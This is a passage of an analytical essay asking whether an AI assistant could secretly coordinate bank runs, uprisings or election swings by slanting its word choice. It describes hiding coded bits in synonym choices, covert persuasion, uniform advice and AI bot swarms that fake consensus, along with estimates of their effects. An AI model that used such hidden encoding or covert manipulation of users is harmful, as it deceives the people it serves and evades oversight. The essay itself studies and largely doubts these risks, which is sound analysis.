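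The campaigner could also hide the instruction in choices between synonyms. If "mug" stands for 0 and "cup" for 1, each choice carries one bit, and 29 choices are enough. A passage with 100 optional words, like the one in the science-fiction plot, could include the instruction three times. So the objection can't be that word choice has too little room for a target and a time.

### Sending a message and shifting a tendency

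The difficulty is that readers don't know the code. *Quantifying the speech-gesture relation with massive multimodal datasets* describes how, in information theory, a sender selects a message, encodes it in a signal and transmits it, and a receiver decodes the signal to recover the message. The Portuguese officers could decode a song on the radio because they had agreed on its meaning beforehand. Someone reading about a bank doesn't know that the choice between "aggressive" and "ambitious" stands for anything, and doesn't know which other words belong to the code or what they mean.

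People can respond to an arbitrary signal if they interpret it in the same way. Economists call such a signal a sunspot, after a nineteenth-century theory linking solar activity to the business cycle. A sunspot has no bearing on what anything is worth, but it can change what people do if they expect others to follow it. Duffy and Fisher's *Sunspots in the Laboratory* (2005) showed that sunspots could influence experimental markets, but only when traders shared an understanding of what the signal meant. The signals always had an effect when traders could not see one another's offers, but only occasionally when they could.

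A slight preference for a word is much harder to read than a fixed code. Suppose the assistant conveys each 0 or 1 only by leaning, so that it uses one synonym 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, each choice then carries at most

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.029 bits

At that rate, conveying 29 bits takes about 1,000 word choices. A reader would have to record all of them and decode them with a perfect codebook.

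The lean can change a depositor's tendencies, which is different from telling her something. If she hears "withdraw your money at nine on Monday", she knows what the speaker wants. She can do it or refuse, and a friend can correct her if she misheard the day. But she could become twice as likely to withdraw her money on any given day without learning which day to choose. Her neighbour might undergo the same change and write to the newspaper instead, and neither would have misunderstood anything.

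Comparing conversations wouldn't help users much. Yakura and colleagues point out that a chatbot gives each user a unique response, though all come from the same underlying distribution. Unlike two readers of the same newspaper, who can point to the same sentence, two chatbot users might have to go through hundreds of conversations to find that one adjective came up more often than it should.

### The busiest day

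Suppose, generously, that a campaign of slanted wording makes a million people withdraw their money, each at a time of their own. Their dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 90 days, so about two-thirds of them act within the middle six months. When the spread is this wide, the share who act on the busiest day is close to

1/(90 × √(2π)) ≈ 0.44%

That is about 4,400 people. If they split evenly over ten banks, as they might without a common target, each bank gets about 440.

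If somebody instead names a date, and people's actions fall around it with a standard deviation of one day, about 38 per cent of the people, or 383,000, act on that date. The table shows some spreads in between.

| Standard deviation | Share who act on the busiest day | People, out of a million | People at each bank, if they split over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 38% | 383,000 | 38,300 |
| 7 days | 5.7% | 57,000 | 5,700 |
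| 30 days | 1.3% | 13,300 | 1,330 |
| 90 days | 0.44% | 4,400 | 440 |

In the invented town, the bank failed if more than a fifth of its depositors came on the same day. If each of these ten banks has 100,000 depositors and is equally fragile, it can survive 20,000 withdrawals in a day. It would easily survive the 440 but not the 38,300. The busiest day would bring more than 20,000 people to each bank only if the standard deviation were below about two days.

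The spreads in the table are assumptions, because nobody seems to have measured how long people take to act after a gradual change in the words they read. The best indirect evidence is the rise of "delve", which peaked about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Opinions and decisions that followed the vocabulary would presumably change at least as slowly, so 90 days might be too short.

There is better evidence that a public prompt can bring people's actions close together in time. Many media campaigns had failed to raise American organ donation rates. On 1 May 2012, Facebook began letting members list themselves as organ donors on their profiles. It notified their friends and offered a link to the official state registry. *Social media and organ donor registration* (2013) reports that online registrations across the United States rose from an average of 616 a day to 13,054 on the first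 day. The increase ranged from about sevenfold in Michigan to 109-fold in Georgia, and registrations stayed above their usual level for the next 12 days. Registrations through motor vehicle offices didn't rise during this period, which suggests that most of the increase came from the prompt and the link rather than a general surge of enthusiasm.

A larger movement followed Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter on 27 October 2022. Many users looked for an alternative, and the most prominent was Mastodon, a social network of thousands of independently run servers. *Flocking to Mastodon* (Bin Zia, He and colleagues, 2023) cites Mastodon's announcement on 12 November that more than a million people had registered since the takeover. If registrations had been spread evenly over those 16 days, about 6 per cent would have come each day, close to the figure for a standard deviation of one week. Some of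 these people may not have come from Twitter. Those who did risked little by moving early, because they could keep their Twitter accounts.

Both events were public and obvious, and gave people something they could do immediately. Organ donors also didn't need anyone else to join them. We can't infer from either event how closely people would keep to a named date for something dangerous. The 38 per cent is also only the share of people who act at some point, and most of those who pledged to storm Area 51 never went.

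Naming a date may not help if it is far away. In *Procrastination and the non‐monotonic effect of deadlines on task completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2022) invited people to fill in an online survey that would earn a donation for charity, with a deadline of a week, a month or none. The response rate was lowest with the one-month deadline and highest with no deadline, and many people in the no-deadline and one-week groups responded early. The invitation itself seems to have prompted people to act promptly, while the one-month deadline seems to have led them to think they could wait. A deadline differs from an appointment because people can respond at any time before it, but the result suggests that a request without a date can lead people to act at around the same time. Lexical steering includes neither a request nor a date.

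A system could try to set a common date by changing its wording for every user on the same morning. But people would see the new word only when they next asked about the bank, which might be that day or months later. Even those who saw it the first morning would have no reason to rush to the bank if the wording had only changed from "ambitious" to "aggressive". A change from "ambitious" to "about to fail" might send them there, but that is a claim about the bank, and someone would soon quote it in public. So lexical steering does not supply a common time. It doesn't supply a trigger either, because there is no event that everyone can see.

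### Secrecy and coordination

Words can coordinate people. Egyptians who planned to protest on 25 January 2011 used the hashtag #jan25, which gave the date. Anyone could search for the hashtag, see how many others were using it, and know that those people could do the same. Slogans and the names of movements help people coordinate in a similar way, because people notice them and can tell that others have noticed them too.

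Lexical steering depends on people not noticing it. In the experiment with "mug" and "cup", only about 3 per cent of the players noticed the slant. That low rate suits someone who wants to influence people secretly, but it means the vocabulary fails as a signal. At the same rate, 30 of the town's 1,000 depositors would notice, fewer than the 200 the bank can pay in a day.

Making the signal more obvious would also reveal it to the bank. Suppose 20 of the bank's employees use the same assistant. If each user independently has a 3 per cent chance of noticing the signal, the chance that all 20 employees miss it is 54 per cent. A run would require roughly a fifth of users to notice, even if everyone who noticed acted on it. At that rate, the chance that all 20 employees miss it falls to about 1 per cent. The bank could then complain to the company that runs the assistant, borrow cash or ask the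 government for a guarantee.

A million strangers could hardly agree on a secret code, as the Portuguese officers did, without someone telling the bank.

The conflict is only partial, however, because the author of the signal can stay hidden even though the signal has to be public. People who repeat a slogan rarely know who first thought of it, and a campaigner might not mind everyone knowing the slogan as long as nobody traced it to the assistant.

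### Making one name stand out

Someone who fears lexical steering can therefore reply that the system could coordinate people without a coded instruction, by mentioning one bank or one date slightly more often than others until it comes to mind first for most people. People trying to match one another tend to choose what stands out, so they would tend to choose that bank or date. A single system could also influence nearly everyone in the same direction, so a customer who assumed that others had the same bank in mind would usually be right.

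An experiment in *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017) tests part of this reply. It put 288 students in Berlin into groups of six. In each of 80 rounds, players paired off within their group and each chose a number from 0 to 100. They earned the most when both chose the same number, and less the further apart their choices were. A match earned each player €2 if the experimenters later picked that round for payment. Players could match on any number, but 50 was the safest choice because it could never be more than 50 away from the partner's.

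In some versions of the game, players first saw a signal, either 0 or 100, that had no effect on their earnings. In some of these versions, both partners saw the same public signal. In others, each saw a private signal that matched the partner's with a probability the researchers announced in advance.

| Signal | Chance that partners saw the same signal | What the groups did | Pairs who chose the same number or were one apart |
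|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | All settled on 50 | 92% |
| Private | 62.5% | All settled on 50 | 85% |
| Private | 90.5% | Two came to base their choices on the signal | 65% |
| Public | 100% | All followed the signal | 83% |

In theory, players should ignore private signals even when they nearly always match. Suppose my signal is 100 and I expect my partner to choose whatever number she sees. There is a 9.5 per cent chance that she saw 0, so my best choice is about 90. If she reasons the same way about me, she should move to about 83, then I should move to 77, and so on until we both reach 50. If the signals match 62.5 per cent of the time, the same reasoning takes us from 100 to 62.5 to 53, so we reach 50 much sooner.

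The two groups that used their private signals anyway are the best evidence for the reply, because they show that people can act on a shared leaning without common knowledge. But the mistake lost them only about two cents. A player whose partner followed her own signal could expect €1.81 by doing the same and €1.83 by making the best possible choice, so working out the better answer was hardly worth the effort. A worker who makes the same mistake in a strike stands to lose far more.

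The players also had a lot of help. They knew that their partners had received signals, how the computer generated the signals and how often they would match. They had 80 rounds to learn from, and they had to choose a number every time. A customer of the bank knows nothing about anyone else's exposure to its name, and she can stay at home.

In another version, players received both a public signal and private ones that could differ from it and from each other. They followed the public signal less reliably than when it was the only one, and some groups ended up ignoring every signal or never settled on a strategy. Slanted wording that varied from user to user might therefore make a public trigger less effective.

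The reply fails for the depositors because they can stay at home. A depositor can infer from a name that stands out which bank the others would choose if they acted, but not whether they will act. If she lives in the town with six banks, puts the chance of a run on one of them at 10 per cent and has no idea which, then her estimate for the High Street bank is less than 2 per cent. If the tilt makes her 80 per cent sure that any run would be on that bank, her estimate rises to 8 per cent. Even if she were certain of it, her estimate would rise only to 10 per cent. With the payoffs from the one-bank town, it has to be above 20 per cent for the trip to be worthwhile.

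Now suppose that bad news about all six banks has raised her estimate of a run on one of them to 30 per cent. Without the tilt, she would put the risk at 5 per cent for each bank and stay at home. The tilt raises her estimate for the High Street bank to 24 per cent, so she goes. This determines which bank fails, but nobody would have acted without the news.

Steering people through word choice can partly supply the required common target. It can help people choose between banks when they are already looking for one, though a small lead among many banks may not be enough. It does not supply the mutual expectation that is also required.

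The move from Twitter to Mastodon shows that, after a public trigger, a well-known name can narrow people's choices without bringing them all to one place. Bin Zia and colleagues traced 136,009 people who left Twitter for 2,879 Mastodon servers. The largest number joined mastodon.social, the network's flagship and probably its best-known server. The most popular quarter of the servers, about 720 of them, ended up with 96 per cent of the people.

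Some migrants later corrected their choice of server by watching others. About 4 per cent changed servers. Of the people each switcher followed who had also moved to Mastodon, an average of 47 per cent joined the switcher's second server at some point, compared with 11 per cent for the first. Most of those on the second server had joined it before the switcher did. Where people can see one another's choices and move easily, they don't all have to guess the right target at the start.

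Covertly favouring a date has the same limits. If a movement is already choosing between two anniversaries, it may pick the one people have read about more often, but if nobody is planning anything, people will just see the first of June mentioned rather often. People may also start to mention the assistant's favoured name or date in ordinary conversation, and so learn that others have it in mind. But the campaigner could not control how long that took, and the bank would hear about it too.

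## When does the objection fail?

The objection never applied to elections, because a voter doesn't need to know what her neighbours are planning. In a close enough race, a system that shifted opinion slightly could change the result without coordinating anyone.

### A race decided by 330 votes

Some races are very close. In 2024 Republicans kept control of the US House of Representatives by winning three districts by 799, 2,448 and 4,062 votes, according to Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election*. Nearly 148 million people voted for House candidates that year. If 3,657 Republican voters in those three districts had voted Democratic instead, Democrats would have won all three seats and the majority.

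The November 2026 election also had close races. *Recounts Loom in Three Tight US House Races* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the Democrat Chuck Hubbard led in North Carolina's 5th District by about 330 votes out of more than 286,000 before a recount. He went on to win. Suppose an assistant had favoured one candidate through its choice of words. The metaphor experiments suggested, on generous assumptions, that a loaded word might change what 0.7 to 2 per cent of people do. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

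The number of people reached is also uncertain. In October 2026, 8 per cent of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the election, while about half used them for some purpose, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). The table applies both shares to the district's 286,000 voters.

| Voters reached | Change in the margin if 0.7% switch | Change in the margin if 2% switch |
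|---|---|---|
| 8% (about 22,900) | 320 votes | 920 votes |
| 50% (143,000) | 2,000 votes | 5,700 votes |

Three of the four figures are larger than Hubbard's lead, and the fourth just misses it.

The estimates are probably too high. They are based on the assumptions that everyone uses the same assistant, that it slants every relevant conversation the same way, and that voters have no fixed loyalties. If nine in ten voters could not be persuaded, the largest figure would fall from 5,700 votes to 570, and the smallest to 32. People who ask chatbots about elections are also younger than average, and younger Americans vote less.

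A slight slant also has to compete with rival persuasion. Outside groups spent $234 million on the ten closest House races of 2024, including nearly $14 million on the race that drew the least. The two sides' spending may largely cancel out, however, in which case a small extra push could decide the race. But even a campaign that hasn't noticed the slant can spend more when it sees its candidate slipping in the polls.

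A campaign has to guess where the close races will be. Inside Elections found that national Democrats had made no serious effort in two of the five closest races of 2022. An assistant that used the same slant everywhere would reach every close district without having to identify any.

Word choice could also affect an election by changing who votes, but each extra voter changes the margin by only one, and the evidence for such an effect is poor. Bryan and colleagues reported that the wording "to be a voter" raised turnout by 11 to 14 points compared with "to vote". When a replication failed, they objected that it used elections few people cared about. In response, Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, repeated the comparison the day before the 2016 presidential election, with 2,219 registered voters in seven states. Turnout was 75.9 per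 cent in the "voter" group, 78.5 per cent in the "vote" group and 77.8 per cent among people who answered questions about shopping. By the standard formula, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the first two groups is about −6.6 to 1.4 points, which rules out the original gain but not a gain of 0.7 points.

None of this would matter in most elections. Democrats won the national House vote in 2026 by 14 points (NPR, *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years*, 2026). By early December they had won at least 259 seats (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026), so an influencer who wanted to deny them a majority would have had to reverse 42 results instead of three. Even in 2024, only six of the 435 races finished within one percentage point. An influencer who wants a particular result can't rely on the race being close, but the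 objection about synchrony gives no reason to think close races are safe.

### Waiting for someone else's trigger

A bank run has no official date, but an influencer could prepare opinion and wait for an event that prompts people to act at the same time, as Nepal's ban on social media did after weeks of angry hashtags. In the town with six banks, slanted wording was useless on an ordinary day, but after bad news about all six, it could decide which one failed.

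A widely used assistant is well suited to a plan that depends on a future scandal. In one of Hackenburg's experiments, the effect of a single persuasive conversation had mostly faded after ten months. If suitable scandals happen at random, once every two years on average, there is only a 34 per cent chance of one within ten months, so the effect of a one-off campaign would usually have worn off before a scandal happened. People who consult the same assistant every week would be exposed to its slant repeatedly, which might sustain their distrust for years.

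However, an influencer who waits for a trigger doesn't choose when it comes. The scandal may come after the influencer has lost control of the assistant, or when the bank has plenty of cash. The influencer also doesn't choose what people do with their distrust. Alarmed depositors might withdraw their money, but they might instead demand that the government guarantee every deposit, which would make the bank safer.

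Even people who prepare an uprising openly can lose control of its direction. Many East German activists who had kept opposition alive in the 1980s wanted to reform their country, not abolish it. In the free election of March 1990, an alliance of leading opposition groups received 2.9 per cent of the vote, while parties that favoured rapid unification with West Germany won easily.

Losing control matters less to someone who would be content with any disorder. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, who thought Russian operatives were trying to create "a sense of chaos and anarchy". Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, says one Russian operation tries to attach itself to stories that Americans are already telling each other.

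But besides drawing on prepared opinion, the operation makes up specific accusations, and it can invent a new one the day after an event. A preference for "aggressive" over "ambitious" can't be directed at specific events in this way. It may make people react more strongly to a trigger, but other factors determine the timing and most of the direction of their reaction.

### Five directors instead of 1,000 depositors

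An influencer could avoid the problem of mass coordination by influencing a few people with power. Suppose a bank has five directors who will vote on whether to close the High Street branch. Three votes are enough, and all five directors know from the agenda what they are deciding and when.

Slanted wording would be a weak way to influence the directors. If it raises each director's chance of voting for closure from 50 to 50.7 per cent, the chance of a majority for closure rises from 50 to 51.3 per cent. Even if each director's chance rises to 52 per cent, the chance of a majority rises only to 53.7 per cent. With the smaller effect, the slant would change one vote on the board about once in 29 meetings.

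A shift of 0.7 per cent is much more dependable in a large group. Among 143,000 voters, it changes about 1,000 votes, give or take a few dozen, but among five directors it nearly always changes none. Someone who needs three particular people to agree would do better to talk to them, mislead them with a false report or bribe them.

Small effects could still add up over many small groups. If 1,000 boards each voted on a similar question, the same slant would produce about 13 extra decisions in the influencer's favour. That might matter to a company that sells to all of them, but as in an election, it works because many separate decisions add up without coordination.

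A few people can also matter because others listen to them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) considers countries where much of the population is offline, citing an estimate that 36 per cent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. The minority who are online include many of the journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders who shape national debate, and what they read there can reach everyone else by radio and word of mouth.

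This could help lexical steering, because a radio presenter who picks up the word "aggressive" from an assistant will repeat it to an audience that knows others are listening. But her listeners will hear only an unflattering adjective, which won't bring them to the bank on Monday unless she also mentions that day.

Influence operations that use well-placed people give those people specific content to pass on. KPBS reports that two fake videos about a Senate candidate appeared in October 2026 on an X account with few followers. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and one video had about 857,000 views within a day. The operation needed three popular accounts, at least one of which had advertised for paid partnerships, and did not have to change the vocabulary of a million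 people first.

### The same advice to everyone

An assistant can also talk to everyone, so it could tell each person to do the same thing. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1974 how private recommendations can coordinate people who never communicate with each other.

Suppose Ruth and Tom both want to picket a bank, but one person picketing alone achieves nothing. Ruth would rather picket North Bank, which overcharged her, and Tom would rather picket South Bank. The table shows what each gains.

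| | Tom goes to North | Tom goes to South |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth goes to North | Ruth 2, Tom 1 | Both 0 |
| Ruth goes to South | Both 0 | Ruth 1, Tom 2 |

This kind of conflict undermined focal points in the laboratory. Without help, Ruth and Tom may end up in an equilibrium where each goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They then meet only four times in nine and gain an average of two-thirds of a point each.

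Suppose an assistant tosses a coin and privately tells both Ruth and Tom to go to North if it lands heads and to South if it lands tails. Both know this rule. If Ruth gets the message "South", she knows Tom has got it too. She gains 1 point by going to South and nothing by going to North, so she goes to South even though she likes it less. Tom reasons the same way when the message is "North". They always meet, and each gains an average of 1.5 points.

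Aumann called such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Nobody can gain by disobeying their own recommendation, as long as the others obey theirs. The recommendations can differ, as when a traffic light coordinates two drivers by showing one a red light and the other a green one.

The advice doesn't have to be perfectly consistent either. If Tom receives the same message as Ruth with probability *m*, she gains *m* on average by obeying the message "South" and 2(1 − *m*) by going to North instead, so she should obey if *m* is above two-thirds. But she has to know that Tom is getting advice from the same source. If she thinks the message is for her alone, she learns nothing from it about where he will be.

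With that knowledge, an assistant could give the 1,000 depositors almost everything they lack. The message "Go to the High Street branch at nine on Monday" specifies the act, the target and the time. A depositor who knows that everyone got the same message, and expects most of them to follow it, also has good reason to think the chance of a run is above one in five.

Shared advice can synchronise people who would rather avoid each other. In January 2018 Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, closed many of its side streets to outsiders at rush hour because navigation apps were sending commuters through them. Each driver wanted an empty road. The drivers didn't need to expect others to take the same route, and they might have stayed away if they had. An assistant that advised every depositor to move her savings as a precaution could cause a bank run in the same way, if each depositor thought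 moving her money was worthwhile whatever the others did.

A Yale study measured how often chatbots give this kind of advice about elections. Of about 2,500 regular chatbot users studied before the 2026 midterms, 36 per cent asked for help choosing a candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic newspaper report. When users asked for a recommendation without giving their own views, only Grok offered one with any regularity, in 14 per cent of such conversations. After users shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent.

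Researchers at Princeton sent fixed questions through people's own ChatGPT accounts and got a very different result (CITP Blog, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have*, 2026). A typical question gave one priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the election. A week after the election, when the researchers asked whom the user should have voted for, ChatGPT named one in 34 of 616. The Yale participants could keep talking and explain themselves, which may account for much of the difference between the studies.

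These recommendations usually depended on the user, so they wouldn't send everyone in the same direction. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests in which reporters played a liberal, an independent and a conservative. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts, four gave both the liberal and the conservative a list that matched their views. If a chatbot helps each side find its own candidates, its effects may largely cancel out. The audience was also small, since in the Pew survey 40 per cent of those who used chatbots for election information wanted suggestions about how to vote, which is about 3 per cent of all adults.

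Chatbots can also repeat the same mistake to many people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video, released the day after early voting began in Texas, that accused the Democratic Senate candidate of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. In October tests reported by NPR, 5.9 per cent of chatbots' answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter. One answer gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. If many voters received that answer, they could miss the same deadline without anyone having planned it.

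In all these cases, the chatbot states something that a user can read and reject. Researchers could count ChatGPT's 34 recommendations, and a bank whose employees use the assistant could ask it the same question its customers ask. Shared advice is a good reason to think an AI system can coordinate people, but it doesn't show that lexical steering can, because lexical steering by definition leaves out the request.

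### Crowds that aren't there

People who are waiting for others to act can be set off by fake participants. Granovetter's second crowd stopped at one rioter because nobody was willing to be the second. A single convincing fake rioter would have set off the other 99.

AI could produce such fakes cheaply. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities and remember earlier exchanges. The accounts would pursue a common goal across several platforms with little human supervision, while varying their tone and adapting to how people respond. Older bot networks can be spotted because they post the same thing at the same time, but these accounts would look like a varied crowd.

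The main risk the paper describes is what it calls synthetic consensus. AI accounts could spread the same view across communities that normally have little contact, and like one another's posts, until the view seemed to have majority support. People would then adjust their own opinions to match what they took to be the norm. The paper also suggests that such accounts could tip a group into action, and cites Centola's experiment on committed minorities, in which a quarter of the group was usually enough to tip the rest. In an online group with 75 real members, 25 fake ones would make up that quarter.

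Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional. They have evidence for some of the components, such as laboratory studies in which AI-written text changed people's beliefs, but not that a whole swarm can change what a population does. The best-measured operation they cite, Russia's on Twitter in 2016, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. They argue that AI removes limits of cost and speed that held back human operators. That is plausible, but posting more doesn't by itself reach more people. The October 2026 paper on Africa still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and expected humans working with AI to be the more immediate danger.

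Reports from the 2026 midterms describe many fake accounts but no demonstrated effect. Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined 168,000 accounts discussing six races and judged about 19,300 to be fake or coordinated, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. Cyabra did not establish who ran them, and there was no evidence that they had changed any votes. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* describes a cruder case, in which a Russian operation's video had 155,300 views but two likes and no reposts.

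A fake crowd is also less convincing when people can check whether it exists. AI accounts can promise to picket a bank, but a customer who walks past will see that nobody is there. Fakes should work better when the action happens online, since a depositor who withdraws money by phone can't see a queue and may have only other people's posts to go by. They could also discourage people from joining, as news of a larger turnout did among the Hong Kong students.

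Accounts that simulate participation could create the expectation that others will act, which slanted wording does not. To do so, they have to post that people are withdrawing their money, ideally naming the bank and the time. Anyone can check that claim, and the bank can deny it.

### Which replies apply to lexical steering

The objection fails completely for elections and other outcomes that add up separate decisions, because they don't need the coordination that lexical steering fails to provide. It fails only in part when an influencer waits for a trigger. Slanted wording could then play a part in a run or an uprising by affecting who suffers and how badly, but the influencer would depend on an event caused by someone else. Pressure on a few powerful people, shared advice and fake crowds are different methods from lexical steering, since they could produce coordinated action without changing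 the public's vocabulary.

One company could, however, combine slanted wording with specific advice. Its assistant could call a bank "aggressive" for a year and then, on the evening of some bad news, advise every depositor to be at the counter at nine the next morning. The year of slanted wording might make the advice more persuasive, but the advice itself would bring the depositors there at the same time, and the bank could read it too.
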